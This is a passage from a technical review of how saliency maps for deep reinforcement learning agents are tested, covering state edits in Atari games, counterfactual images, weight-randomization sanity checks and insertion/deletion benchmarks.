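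Atrey and colleagues conclude that salience does not determine behaviour, but their data include a case where the saliency map was right. The map marked the score as important, and when the researchers changed the score, the agent played worse. The feature claim, that behaviour depends on the displayed score, therefore passed an interventional test. Many people would have expected it to fail, since a human player can ignore the score.

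The weak correlations don't undermine this, because salience and reward measure different things. If a driver relies on her speedometer and someone alters it to show half the true speed, she will drive badly but rely on it as much as before, so a map of her reliance should stay the same. Similarly, the salience of the score reflects how much masking it would change the network's output on one frame, whereas the reward reflects the effect of wrong scores over hundreds of moves. A faithful map therefore has no obvious reason to track the reward.

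How the researchers handled early deaths also affects the numbers. When an agent died before step 1,000, they held its reward at its last value and set its salience to zero for the remaining steps. An early death therefore changes both curves at once, which can create a correlation by itself.

It is still unclear whether the agent uses the score as a clock. A score of 3,000 at the start of a game is so unusual that it might disrupt the network whatever role the score normally plays. Silencing the brain region Nif similarly disrupted birdsong that did not depend on information from Nif. A more specific test would set the score to the value it normally has at another point on the route. If the agent uses the score as a clock, it should make the moves that belong to that point, a pattern of errors that general disruption would not produce.

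### Enemy distance in Amidar

The third claim was that the agent identifies nearby enemies and so avoids them. Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies closer to the player were more salient, so they compared each enemy's salience with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they edited the state to move salient enemies closer or farther away. The results below are for object masking, and a negative number means that closer enemies were more salient.

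| Enemy | Slope, ordinary play | Correlation, ordinary play | Slope, edited positions | Correlation, edited positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.001 | −0.298 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.119 | −0.008 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.008 | −0.275 | −0.011 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.047 | −0.033 | −0.063 |

The paper describes this as no correlation in ordinary play, although two of the correlations, for enemies 3 and 4, are weak but statistically significant, in opposite directions. Enemy 2's correlation of −0.298 is probably a misprint for about −0.03. The reported p-value of 0.35 fits the smaller number, and a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would be highly significant. None of the correlations for edited positions is significant, but their p-values imply only about 100 to 150 observations for each of enemies 2 to 5, too few to detect a correlation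 of 0.1 reliably.

The paper also reports no correlation for the other two kinds of map, but the results in its appendix again contradict this. In the blur-based maps, each of the five enemies was significantly more salient when it was closer to the player in ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. The visual impression that inspired the hypothesis was therefore partly correct for these maps, possibly because the player's figure is nearly always salient and a blur centred on a nearby enemy also covers part of it. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was significant only for enemy 1, at −0.126. For gradient maps, the table for edited positions contains only zeros, including the p-values, which looks more like a failed measurement than a null result.

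A larger problem is that this experiment measures how salience changes with distance, not whether the agent's actions depend on enemies. The map could show no trend either because the agent ignores enemies or because it plans its route around all five and gives distant and nearby ones equal weight. One could test avoidance by placing an enemy in the passage the player is about to enter and comparing how often the player turns away with and without the enemy there.

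### Comparing salient features with the rest

None of the three cases tests whether salience helps to predict what the agent depends on, because the researchers edited only features that were already salient. In Amidar, changing the score, which was salient, hurt the agent's performance. Changing something with low salience, such as a distant enemy's position, might have hurt it just as much. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the map predicts what the agent depends on any better than a random guess would.

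A suitable experiment would go through many frames, make targeted edits to bright and dark features alike, and measure the change in the policy each time. A natural measure is

change = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π(a | s′)|,

where *s* is the original input, *s′* is the input after the edit, and π gives the probability of each action. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. If moving the ball changes the probabilities of left, stay and right from 80%, 10% and 10% to 30%, 10% and 60%, the change is 0.5.

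Suppose that 200 edits to salient features changed the agent's most likely action 60 times, and 200 edits to other features changed it 55 times. The map would then be almost useless for identifying which features the agent's actions depend on, even though the actions often depended on the features it marked. If the edits to other features had changed the action only 4 times, the map would be very informative.

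The edits need to be comparable in size, but this is hard to arrange. Shifting the wall in Breakout alters far more pixels than changing a digit of the score, and some edits produce much stranger boards than others. One option is to take the new value from another moment of real play, so that an edited score is always one the agent has seen before. Another is to edit each feature by several amounts and compare how the agent's actions change as the edits get larger.

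To measure an edit's effect on behaviour over time, a researcher can save a state, run the game from it with and without the edit, and compare what follows. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics puzzle that allows this, and its results show why one comparison isn't enough. In one run of a level with a catapult, removing a deflector caused failure and shrinking the red ball did not. In another run of the same level, where the solution launched the ball directly, shrinking the ball caused failure and removing the deflector did not. An object can thus be essential to one strategy and irrelevant to another, and an average over all runs would make both objects look moderately important.

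The best recent example of edits with stated predictions is *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026), which studied the value estimate of an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. To collect a diamond in Crafter, the player needs an iron pickaxe. The researchers edited states to contain a diamond and an iron pickaxe, only one of them, or neither, and predicted that the value estimate would be highest with both. They left out states in which the agent had the materials to make the pickaxe immediately, because a diamond would be worth something in those states even without the pickaxe.

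The prediction held in 95.61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if the four values were in random order. A similar prediction about iron and a stone pickaxe held in 87.67% of cases. Changing only the diamond could not have revealed that its effect depends on the pickaxe. Editing two features in all combinations is the simplest way to detect such an interaction, which most saliency maps would miss.

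Naderi and colleagues also swapped the inventories of early and late states. Items earn a reward only the first time the player obtains them, so a full inventory means few rewards remain. In 89.1% of pairs, the late inventory lowered the value estimate in both settings, as predicted.

The edits show that the value estimate depends on the right combinations of features. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the value function has learned a model of the world, but a network could learn that a diamond and a pickaxe together precede a reward without being able to predict what will happen next. The tests also examine the value estimate rather than the agent's actions, and they don't involve saliency maps. Their contribution is the design, which would work equally well with action probabilities.

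### Images generated to change the action

An experimenter who edits the game's state directly has to decide in advance which feature to change. To produce a *counterfactual state*, the experimenter instead chooses a different action, and a neural network generates an image, as close as possible to the original, in which the agent would take that action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) built the first such system for agents that play from images, described in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*.

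Their system describes a frame in two parts. The first, E(s), is a compressed description from which training has removed as much as possible of the information that predicts the agent's action. The second is the agent's action probabilities. A generator learns to redraw the frame from both. To make a counterfactual, the system searches for a small change in the agent's internal activity that makes the desired action more likely, computes the new action probabilities, and gives them to the generator with the original E(s). The redrawn frame should differ from the original only in the parts related to the action.

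Olson and colleagues tested this on an agent with a known defect. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another with its own ship hidden from its input, and made sure the two scored about the same. After watching videos, 17 of 30 people (57%) correctly picked the defective agent. After studying the generated images, 27 (90%) did, and 60% could name the defect. The ship never moved in the images for the agent that could not see it. A second group instead saw real frames in which the agent had chosen another action, and its success rate fell from 63% to 47%, perhaps because even 25 million stored frames often contained no close match.

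This is a positive control, since the researchers knew what the agent could not see. However, they trained the defective agent's generator with a different setting to make its changes more visible, so the two sets of images were produced slightly differently. Noticing that an object never changes is also easier than working out how an agent uses an object it can see.

Generated images lack several advantages of state edits. They have no underlying game state, so nobody can continue playing from them. They may also show impossible situations. One of Olson and colleagues' images from Seaquest contained two submarines, although no frame in the training data did. In a test with 30 people, generated frames scored 4.00 for realism on a six-point scale and real frames scored 4.97. The difference was not statistically significant, but a gap of nearly one point is hardly evidence that the two look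 equally real. Saulières reproduces a generated frame that is meant to explain why Ms. Pac-Man would turn left, but she does not appear in it.

Many generated images do not lead the agent to take the intended action. *GANterfactual-RL* treats the task as translating images from one group to another, as other networks turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. Its images led to the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for Olson and colleagues' method. To feed an image to the agent, the researchers repeated it four times, which removes all motion. In Pong, this would hide which way the ball is travelling.

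People still learned something from these images. Participants were asked to name the object that mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents. They averaged 1.65 correct answers out of 3 with the newer method, 1.18 with the older one and 0.8 without any generated images. They were no better at choosing the right agent for a given goal, and some complained about visual artefacts.

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, generate all four frames and use a saliency map to keep the changes small. If *m* is the map, with values from 0 to 1, their training procedure penalises

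‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁,

the total change to the image, weighted most heavily where salience is low. The generated images reached the intended action in 94% to 100% of cases in Pong, but only 46% to 57% in Space Invaders and 39% to 43% in Ms. Pac-Man. In the same tests, Olson and colleagues' method scored between 71% and 100%, far more than in the earlier comparison. Samadi and colleagues report that in two of the games it did so by drawing the same scenes repeatedly. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that an image explains anything.

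These images cannot be used to independently test the saliency map that guided them, because the penalty pushes the changes into the salient region. Finding the changes there shows only that the procedure worked.

All these methods have a more basic problem. A generator learns which features tend to accompany each action, and features that move together in the game will usually move together in the images. If an image shows both the ball and the opponent's paddle in new places, finding out which of them changed the agent's action requires moving them separately. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for agents only in simple settings such as gridworlds and Atari games, where editing the state is comparatively easy.

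### Pong without a helpful opponent

In Pong, the program moves the opponent's paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that agents can learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HackAtari* by editing the original game's memory. In their version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it back. Two memory cells contain the height of the opponent's paddle, but the game recalculates one of them at every step, so changing that one has no effect on play. A researcher who edited that cell by mistake might have concluded that the agent did not need the opponent.

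They made similar edits to other games, and compared PPO agents with a few human players.

| Edit | Agent, original game | Same agent, edited game | Agent trained on edited game | People, original game | People, edited game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars have the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
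| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The Pong agent went from winning easily to losing badly. Agents trained on the edited game scored 18.1, so the edit had not made the game harder. Saliency maps of Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which viewers read as the familiar pattern of sensible play. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but they could not show that the agent used it as a stand-in for the ball.

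The edit shows that the agent depends on how the opponent moves, but not that it ignores the ball. Testing that would require moving the ball while keeping the opponent's paddle in place. A confirmed prediction of which way the agent's paddle moves would also be stronger evidence than a loss of points. If the agent follows the opponent, placing the opponent's paddle higher should make the agent move its own paddle higher.

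The column for agents trained on the edited game is needed to interpret the Kangaroo result. The player earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. With the monkeys removed, the original agent scored zero, but so did agents trained on the edited game. The edit had removed a source of points that guides learning, so the original agent's score is weak evidence about which features it used. Removing the monkeys is a fat-hand edit, even though it makes the game easier for people.

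### Small and simplifying changes across many games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) extended HackAtari to more than 224 variations of 33 games. Some variations are barely visible, such as moving the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels. Others make the game easier, for instance by stopping all the cars in Freeway. The researchers tested agents trained with several learning algorithms on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every type of agent lost a large part of its score overall.

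About 130 people also practised one game each and then played a variation of it. They did better on 13 of 15 variations, slightly worse on one and clearly worse on a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. The most robust of the standard agents, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

The gap between agents and people is large but somewhat exaggerated, because Delfosse and colleagues (2025) chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them and the researchers expected people to do well. This is a form of circular analysis, and the gap would probably be smaller for variations chosen at random. The wider set of tests still leaves little doubt that agents often depend on details people can ignore.

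Some agents in the study received a list of objects and their properties instead of raw pixels. Changing colours hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still did. Knowing that an agent represents the ball and the paddles as separate objects is therefore not enough to know how it uses them.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games in *JAXtari* so that researchers can edit their rules, graphics and state directly. HackAtari can change only what the game stores in memory, so it cannot move objects such as the ladders in Kangaroo, which JAXtari can. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again lost points on most variations, including simplifications. An agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, so it is now practical to repeat an edit on many separately trained agents. This addresses a common weakness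 in the field, since Beylier and colleagues note that most saliency studies look at a single trained agent.

The rewritten games closely resemble the originals but aren't identical, and agents generally can't transfer from one version to the other, so a finding about a JAXtari agent may not hold for an agent trained on the original game. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some edits change the goal, the difficulty or the best way to play, and they recommend reporting changes to appearance, movement and reward separately. If an agent's score drops after a change of colour, that is fairly good evidence that it depended on colour. The same drop after a change in how objects move could mean that the agent relied on a shortcut, or that it had learned a sound way to play the game as it was before the edit.

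## Randomizing the network's weights

Editing a game's state tests whether an agent depends on a feature, but not whether a saliency map reflects anything the agent has learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, would outline the ball, the paddle and the bricks in a frame of Breakout. A viewer might accept the result as a map of what matters to the agent, even though the detector doesn't use the agent.

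Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular saliency methods behave much like edge detectors. In one case, they made two maps of an X-ray used to estimate a child's bone age, one from a network trained for the task and one from a network with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

### The procedure

Their main test is now often called the *weight randomization check*:

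1. Compute the saliency map of a trained network for some input.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same input, and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until every layer is random.
5. Repeat for many inputs and average the similarities.

In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

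Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when the weights are randomized can't show what the network learned. Suppose an agent computes a Q-value as 5*b* + 0*d*, where *b* is the brightness of a pixel on the ball and *d* is the brightness of a pixel on the score display. The gradient map assigns 5 to the ball pixel and 0 to the display pixel. If random weights of −1 and 2 replace the learned ones, the map changes to −1 and 2, so the gradient passes the test. An edge detector would fail because it would produce the same map both times.

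### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Researchers usually report three measures of how similar two maps are. *Rank correlation* ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares small windows at the same place in both maps, and is high if the windows have similar averages and their pixels vary together. The third measure correlates the maps' *histograms of oriented gradients* (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

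The result can depend on whether the researcher keeps the plus and minus signs of the scores. Suppose four pixels have scores of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomization, and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards. The rank correlation is only 0.2, but it is 1 if the researcher first takes absolute values, as many displays do. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar difference with integrated gradients and with the gradient multiplied by the input. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after they had randomized many layers. The rank correlation of the absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

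*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) traced the high correlation for integrated gradients to black pixels. The method gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, whatever the network's weights are. With a black baseline, this applies to nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two sets of random positive scores correlate at more than 0.8 if half of their entries are zeros in the same places, and at about 0.98 if 80% are. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that differed from the baseline, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from multiplying by the image, since two random maps multiplied by the same digit correlate at 0.42.

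*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that this multiplication carries the structure of the image into the map. Without it, structural similarity after randomization was roughly half as high. In a text classifier, the maps changed with or without the multiplication, probably because each word's score is a sum of many positive and negative numbers that tend to cancel. Results for images may therefore not apply to agents that receive other kinds of input.

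A random output layer can also reverse the sign of a whole map, so Huber and colleagues compared the original map with both the new map and its negative and kept the higher similarity. This makes the check stricter, because a map that has only changed sign doesn't count as different.

### Results for image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues tested a large network trained on photographs and several small ones trained on pictures of digits and clothes. The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which combines the feature maps of a late layer according to their gradients. *Guided backpropagation*, which computes a gradient but discards negative values as it goes back through the network, failed because its maps did not change even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

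The structure of an image network can produce a recognisable outline even when its weights are random. In the simplest case, a single layer applies the same small filter at every position, and each neuron is either on or off. The gradient for a pixel then depends only on which neurons around it are on. In an evenly coloured area, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so all pixels get the same score. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. Atari graphics consist largely of flat areas with sharp borders, so a map of this kind would outline the objects that viewers expect an agent to watch.

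### Random labels and shuffled rewards

In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. When they compared its maps with those of a normally trained network, the gradient maps differed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps differed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have taken them as evidence that the network had learned something sensible.

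To adapt the shuffled-label test to an agent, one could record many games, shuffle the rewards among the recorded moments once, and train a network to predict the resulting returns until it has memorised them. A second network would train on the same frames with the true rewards. The frames need to be recorded because agents trained on different rewards play differently and so see different screens. If both value maps highlighted the ball in the same frames, the highlight would not show that either network had learned how the ball relates to scoring. Shuffling rewards during play would be a poor test, because no action would be better than any other and the agent would have little to learn.

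Huber and colleagues randomized only the weights, not the rewards. Beylier and colleagues' design comes close to the weight-randomization check with almost no extra work. They use the same frames throughout training, so any change in the maps must come from the weights. Because training starts from random weights, comparing the first map with the last is much like randomizing the whole network. They present this as a way to separate what an agent has learned from the "edge detector effect".

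### Five methods on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran the weight check on DQN agents for four Atari games: Breakout, Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. The agents played the first two well and the others badly. For 1,000 states of each game, they randomized the network's five layers in order, starting with the output layer, and recomputed the maps. They tested five methods that cover or alter parts of the image: black squares, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME.

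Most of the maps changed about as much as the best gradient maps had in image classifiers, but the blur method's maps hardly changed when the output layer was randomized. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find out why. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but counting only the chosen action in the formula made the maps far more sensitive to the output layer.

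A short calculation suggests why the scoring formula matters so much. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and W the weights of the output layer. The Q-values then change by WΔh, and the original formula gives the region a score of

S = ½ ‖WΔh‖².

If W consists of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are *m* actions, the average score is

½ m σ² ‖Δh‖².

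With random output weights, the average score depends only on how much the hidden layer changes. Suppose that blurring the ball changes two hidden neurons by 3 and 4, while blurring a brick changes them by 0 and 1. The squared changes add up to 25 and 1, so the ball's average score is still 25 times the brick's. The change in a single action's Q-value, however, is as likely to be positive as negative under random weights, so a map of those changes loses the original pattern.

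By this reasoning, the blur map may be faithful to what its formula measures, because blurring the ball disturbs the partly random network's outputs more than blurring a brick does. But if a map looks nearly the same whether the output layer is trained or random, it is little evidence of why the agent chose one action over another. The same calculation applies to the policy outputs that Greydanus and colleagues originally mapped, though Huber and colleagues tested only DQN agents.

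LIME was the other exception. Its maps changed according to rank correlation and structural similarity, but the correlation between their edge histograms stayed very high. Huber and colleagues think the histogram measure is probably at fault. LIME's patches don't depend on the weights, and every pixel in a patch gets the same score. The borders between patches therefore stay in place even if all the scores change, and the histograms pick up those borders.

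The averages over 1,000 states precisely describe how these four networks behave. But they come from only one agent per game, so they give much less information about how the results would vary between agents trained separately on the same game.

### Tasks on which a random network looks right

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failures in image classifiers may be due to the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A map of a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfect.

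They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map is different. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images and trained two networks, one to name the digit and the other to name the shape. In a third, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. When an image contained several objects, it highlighted the one that the label depended on.

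These few example images don't measure how often the method succeeds, but they are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. On the original tasks, someone looking at the map still could not tell a trained network from a random one. Some Atari games resemble MNIST in this respect. A frame of Pong contains little besides a ball, two paddles and the score, so a random network may well respond to the same objects as a trained one. Whether a method passes should therefore depend partly on the game, and a result from Pong may not hold for a more crowded screen.

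### Layers that survive and noise that scores well

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. When the network's weights were randomized, maps from guided backpropagation and several kinds of relevance propagation changed less than gradient maps did. But when the researchers blurred the patches that each map scored highest, the trained network's output fell faster for these methods than for gradient maps.

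A faithful map may change little in this test, partly because randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of it. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after. Strong activity also tends to remain influential. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and contributes positively to a neuron above whose weights are random. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Some networks also have *skip connections*, which copy activity past a layer. Randomizing that layer may barely affect the output, in which case a faithful map should barely change.

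It is therefore useful to record how much the network's outputs change, as well as how much the map changes, because an unchanged map is wrong only if the network has begun to respond to different parts of its input.

Binder and colleagues also show that random noise gets an excellent score. Structural similarity contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two windows, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is 0.005, which looks like a dramatic response to randomization. If a smooth, faithful map keeps a covariance of 0.5 because the lower layers still work, the factor is 0.50, which looks much worse. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so part of their good performance in 2018 may have come from noise.

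Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to changes in the weights. They recommend using the check only to decide whether there is an effect, not to rank methods that pass. This advice also applies to agents. The contrast between the two versions of the blur score is informative because both use the same network and altered image. Small differences in similarity between, say, RISE and SARFA are not informative.

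### Repaired versions and recent use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes to fix the test. One reduces noise by adding slight random changes to the input 50 times and averaging the 50 maps before comparing the trained and randomized networks. They also randomize the layers from the bottom up. Averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient methods, as one would expect if noise had been helping them. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so noise explains only part of it.

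The other repair randomizes the whole network at once and avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates the *entropy* ξ, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase,

(ξ after − ξ before) ÷ ξ before.

If the saliency scores are split evenly between two bins before randomization and among four bins afterwards, the entropy rises from 1 bit to 2 bits, and the result is 1. This removes the advantage of methods that are noisy from the start, because their entropy is already high. But entropy does not depend on where the scores are in the map. If a bright spot moved from the ball to the score display, the result would be zero.

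Hedström and colleagues compared the three versions by how consistently they behaved under small and large disturbances. In each of 16 combinations of networks, data and methods, one of the repaired versions was the most reliable, though often by a small margin. The entropy version also ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the order from 2018. The maps from all ten saliency methods changed to some degree under randomization, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten methods pass a yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had judged that guided backpropagation fails, and there is no agreed threshold for deciding which verdict is right.

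Researchers still use this check in several forms. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and reports one minus the absolute correlation between the maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of an image classifier and finds that the maps from a new kind of relevance propagation barely change, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Some similarity is expected because all the earlier layers keep their trained weights, but a value this high suggests that the maps hardly depend on the last three layers.

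*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure still matters. After full randomization, a map built into an image classifier had a *cosine similarity* of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means that all the scores kept the same proportions. By this measure the map had hardly changed, but the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, and chance alone would give 10%. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for maps whose scores are all positive and close together. For example, if the scores of two pixels change from 5 and 6 to 6 and 5, the cosine similarity is 0.98 even though their order has reversed.

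### A wrong map that passes

A method that fails a well-designed check misses part of what the network learned, but the features it highlights may still matter. For example, a program that always highlights the ball in Breakout would fail, even though most agents presumably need the ball. But the program would highlight the ball just as brightly for an agent that ignored it. In the terms used for brain imaging, the highlight has a Bayes factor of 1, so it is no evidence of whether the agent uses the ball.

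*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient. It is easy to build a wrong map that passes them. For the agent that computes its Q-value as 5*b* + 0*d*, swapping the two gradient scores produces a map that gives the ball 0 and the score display 5, which is the opposite of the truth. When the weights are replaced with random values of −1 and 2, the swapped scores become 2 and −1. The wrong map changes exactly as much as the correct one, so it passes.

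The same trick works on a whole screen if a researcher mirrors the gradient map from left to right, so that a ball on the left produces a bright spot on the right. Mirroring rearranges the original map and the randomized map in the same way, so it changes neither their rank correlation nor their entropy. The mirrored map therefore does as well as the gradient map on both measures. A researcher can detect the error only by changing the features themselves, for instance by removing the ball and finding that the Q-value drops although the map gave the ball a score of zero.

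## Removing and restoring input features

A mirrored gradient map can pass the weight randomization check, so researchers also need to test whether the pixels a map highlights affect the network's output. They usually rank the pixels by score, remove or restore them in that order, and measure how fast the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a *deletion curve*, a researcher starts with the complete image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with an uninformative fill, such as black, then runs the network again and records the output. The researcher repeats this down the ranking until only the fill is left. To draw an *insertion curve*, the researcher starts with only the fill and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. If the map is faithful, the deletion curve should fall quickly and the insertion curve should rise quickly. The *area under the curve* summarizes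 each curve as a single number, which is essentially the curve's average height when the steps are equal.

Suppose an agent's Q-value for moving left is 10 on the complete screen and 0 on a black one. The ball contributes 6, the paddle 3, the bricks 1 and the score display nothing.

| Order of the map | Output as features return | Average | Output as features disappear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
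| Ball, paddle, bricks, score | 0, 6, 9, 10, 10 | 7 | 10, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Score, bricks, paddle, ball | 0, 0, 1, 4, 10 | 3 | 10, 10, 9, 6, 0 | 7 |

A random order would average 5 on both curves, so the accurate map does better than chance on both tests and the reversed map does worse.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual formula for a deletion test. If f(x₀) is the output for the complete image and f(xₖ) the output after *k* of *L* steps, the score is

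1 ÷ (L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)],

averaged over all the images. For the accurate map above, this is (6 + 9 + 10 + 10) ÷ 5 = 7. Researchers sometimes remove the lowest-scoring pixels first instead, in which case a faithful map should produce a slow decline.

### The insertion benchmark for Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran an insertion test on the four DQN agents they had used for the weight randomization check. They avoided deletion because it too closely resembles how most of their maps are made. For 1,000 states of each game, they started with a fully covered screen and restored 84 of its 7,056 pixel positions (about 1.2%) at a time.

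They ran the test with two fills and two outputs. One fill was black, and the other gave each pixel a random brightness. One output was the Q-value of the chosen action. They divided it by its value on the complete screen because the Ms. Pac-Man agent's Q-values were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. The other output was the advantage, which they estimated as the Q-value minus the average Q-value of all actions. As a baseline, they repeated the test with maps made of random numbers.

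The table shows the best of the seven variants compared, with the score of the random maps in brackets. "Occlusion" means covering small squares of the screen, and "Blur" is the method of Greydanus and colleagues.

| Game | Q-value, black fill | Advantage, black fill | Q-value, random fill | Advantage, random fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
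| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Blur 0.38 (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

With black fill, the best maps scored far better than random ones. With random fill and the advantage as output, no method showed any sign of beating random maps in Frostbite or Space Invaders. The random maps scored higher than every method in both games, but the differences are too small to be meaningful, since the Frostbite scores varied by about 1.2 from state to state, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.04. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA had the best score on the advantage with black fill but scored −0.74 with random fill, well below the random maps.

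Some of the scores are oddly high. Every normalized curve ends at 1, so an average of 3.08 means that partly restored screens typically received much higher Q-values than the complete screen. This can happen even when the map is faithful. If a pellet adds 8 to the Q-value and a ghost subtracts 4, restoring the pellet first raises the value to 8 before the ghost lowers it to 4. It can also happen because a black screen with a few bright pixels is so unfamiliar that the agent's estimates are unreliable. Huber and colleagues found that agents sometimes valued a completely covered screen more highly than the real one. The area under the curve doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

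### A map tested with its own perturbation

The fill matters so much partly because the test can repeat the procedure that produced the map. Huber and colleagues demonstrated this by changing the colour of the squares in the occlusion method from black to gray and leaving everything else the same. These are the results for Q-values in Ms. Pac-Man:

| Map | Tested with black fill | Tested with random fill |
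|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with gray squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random numbers | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version does very well with one fill and worse than random maps with the other. Gray probably suits the random fill because random brightness between black and white averages to gray. SARFA behaved similarly. When it used blurring instead of black circles, its score on the advantage in Frostbite with random fill rose from 0.20 to 0.73, above the 0.40 that random maps scored. The poor results with random fill therefore show that a map made with one kind of change is a poor guide to the effects of another, not that the methods find nothing.

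A high insertion score is good evidence for a pixel claim about the change used in the test. It is much weaker evidence for a claim about "the most relevant region", because which region is most relevant depends on the change. For most Atari games, black fill is arguably more useful than random noise, because it roughly amounts to deleting objects, while noise doesn't correspond to any object in the game. But black fill can't show whether the agent relies on a dark gap in the bricks, because restoring the gap to a black screen changes nothing.

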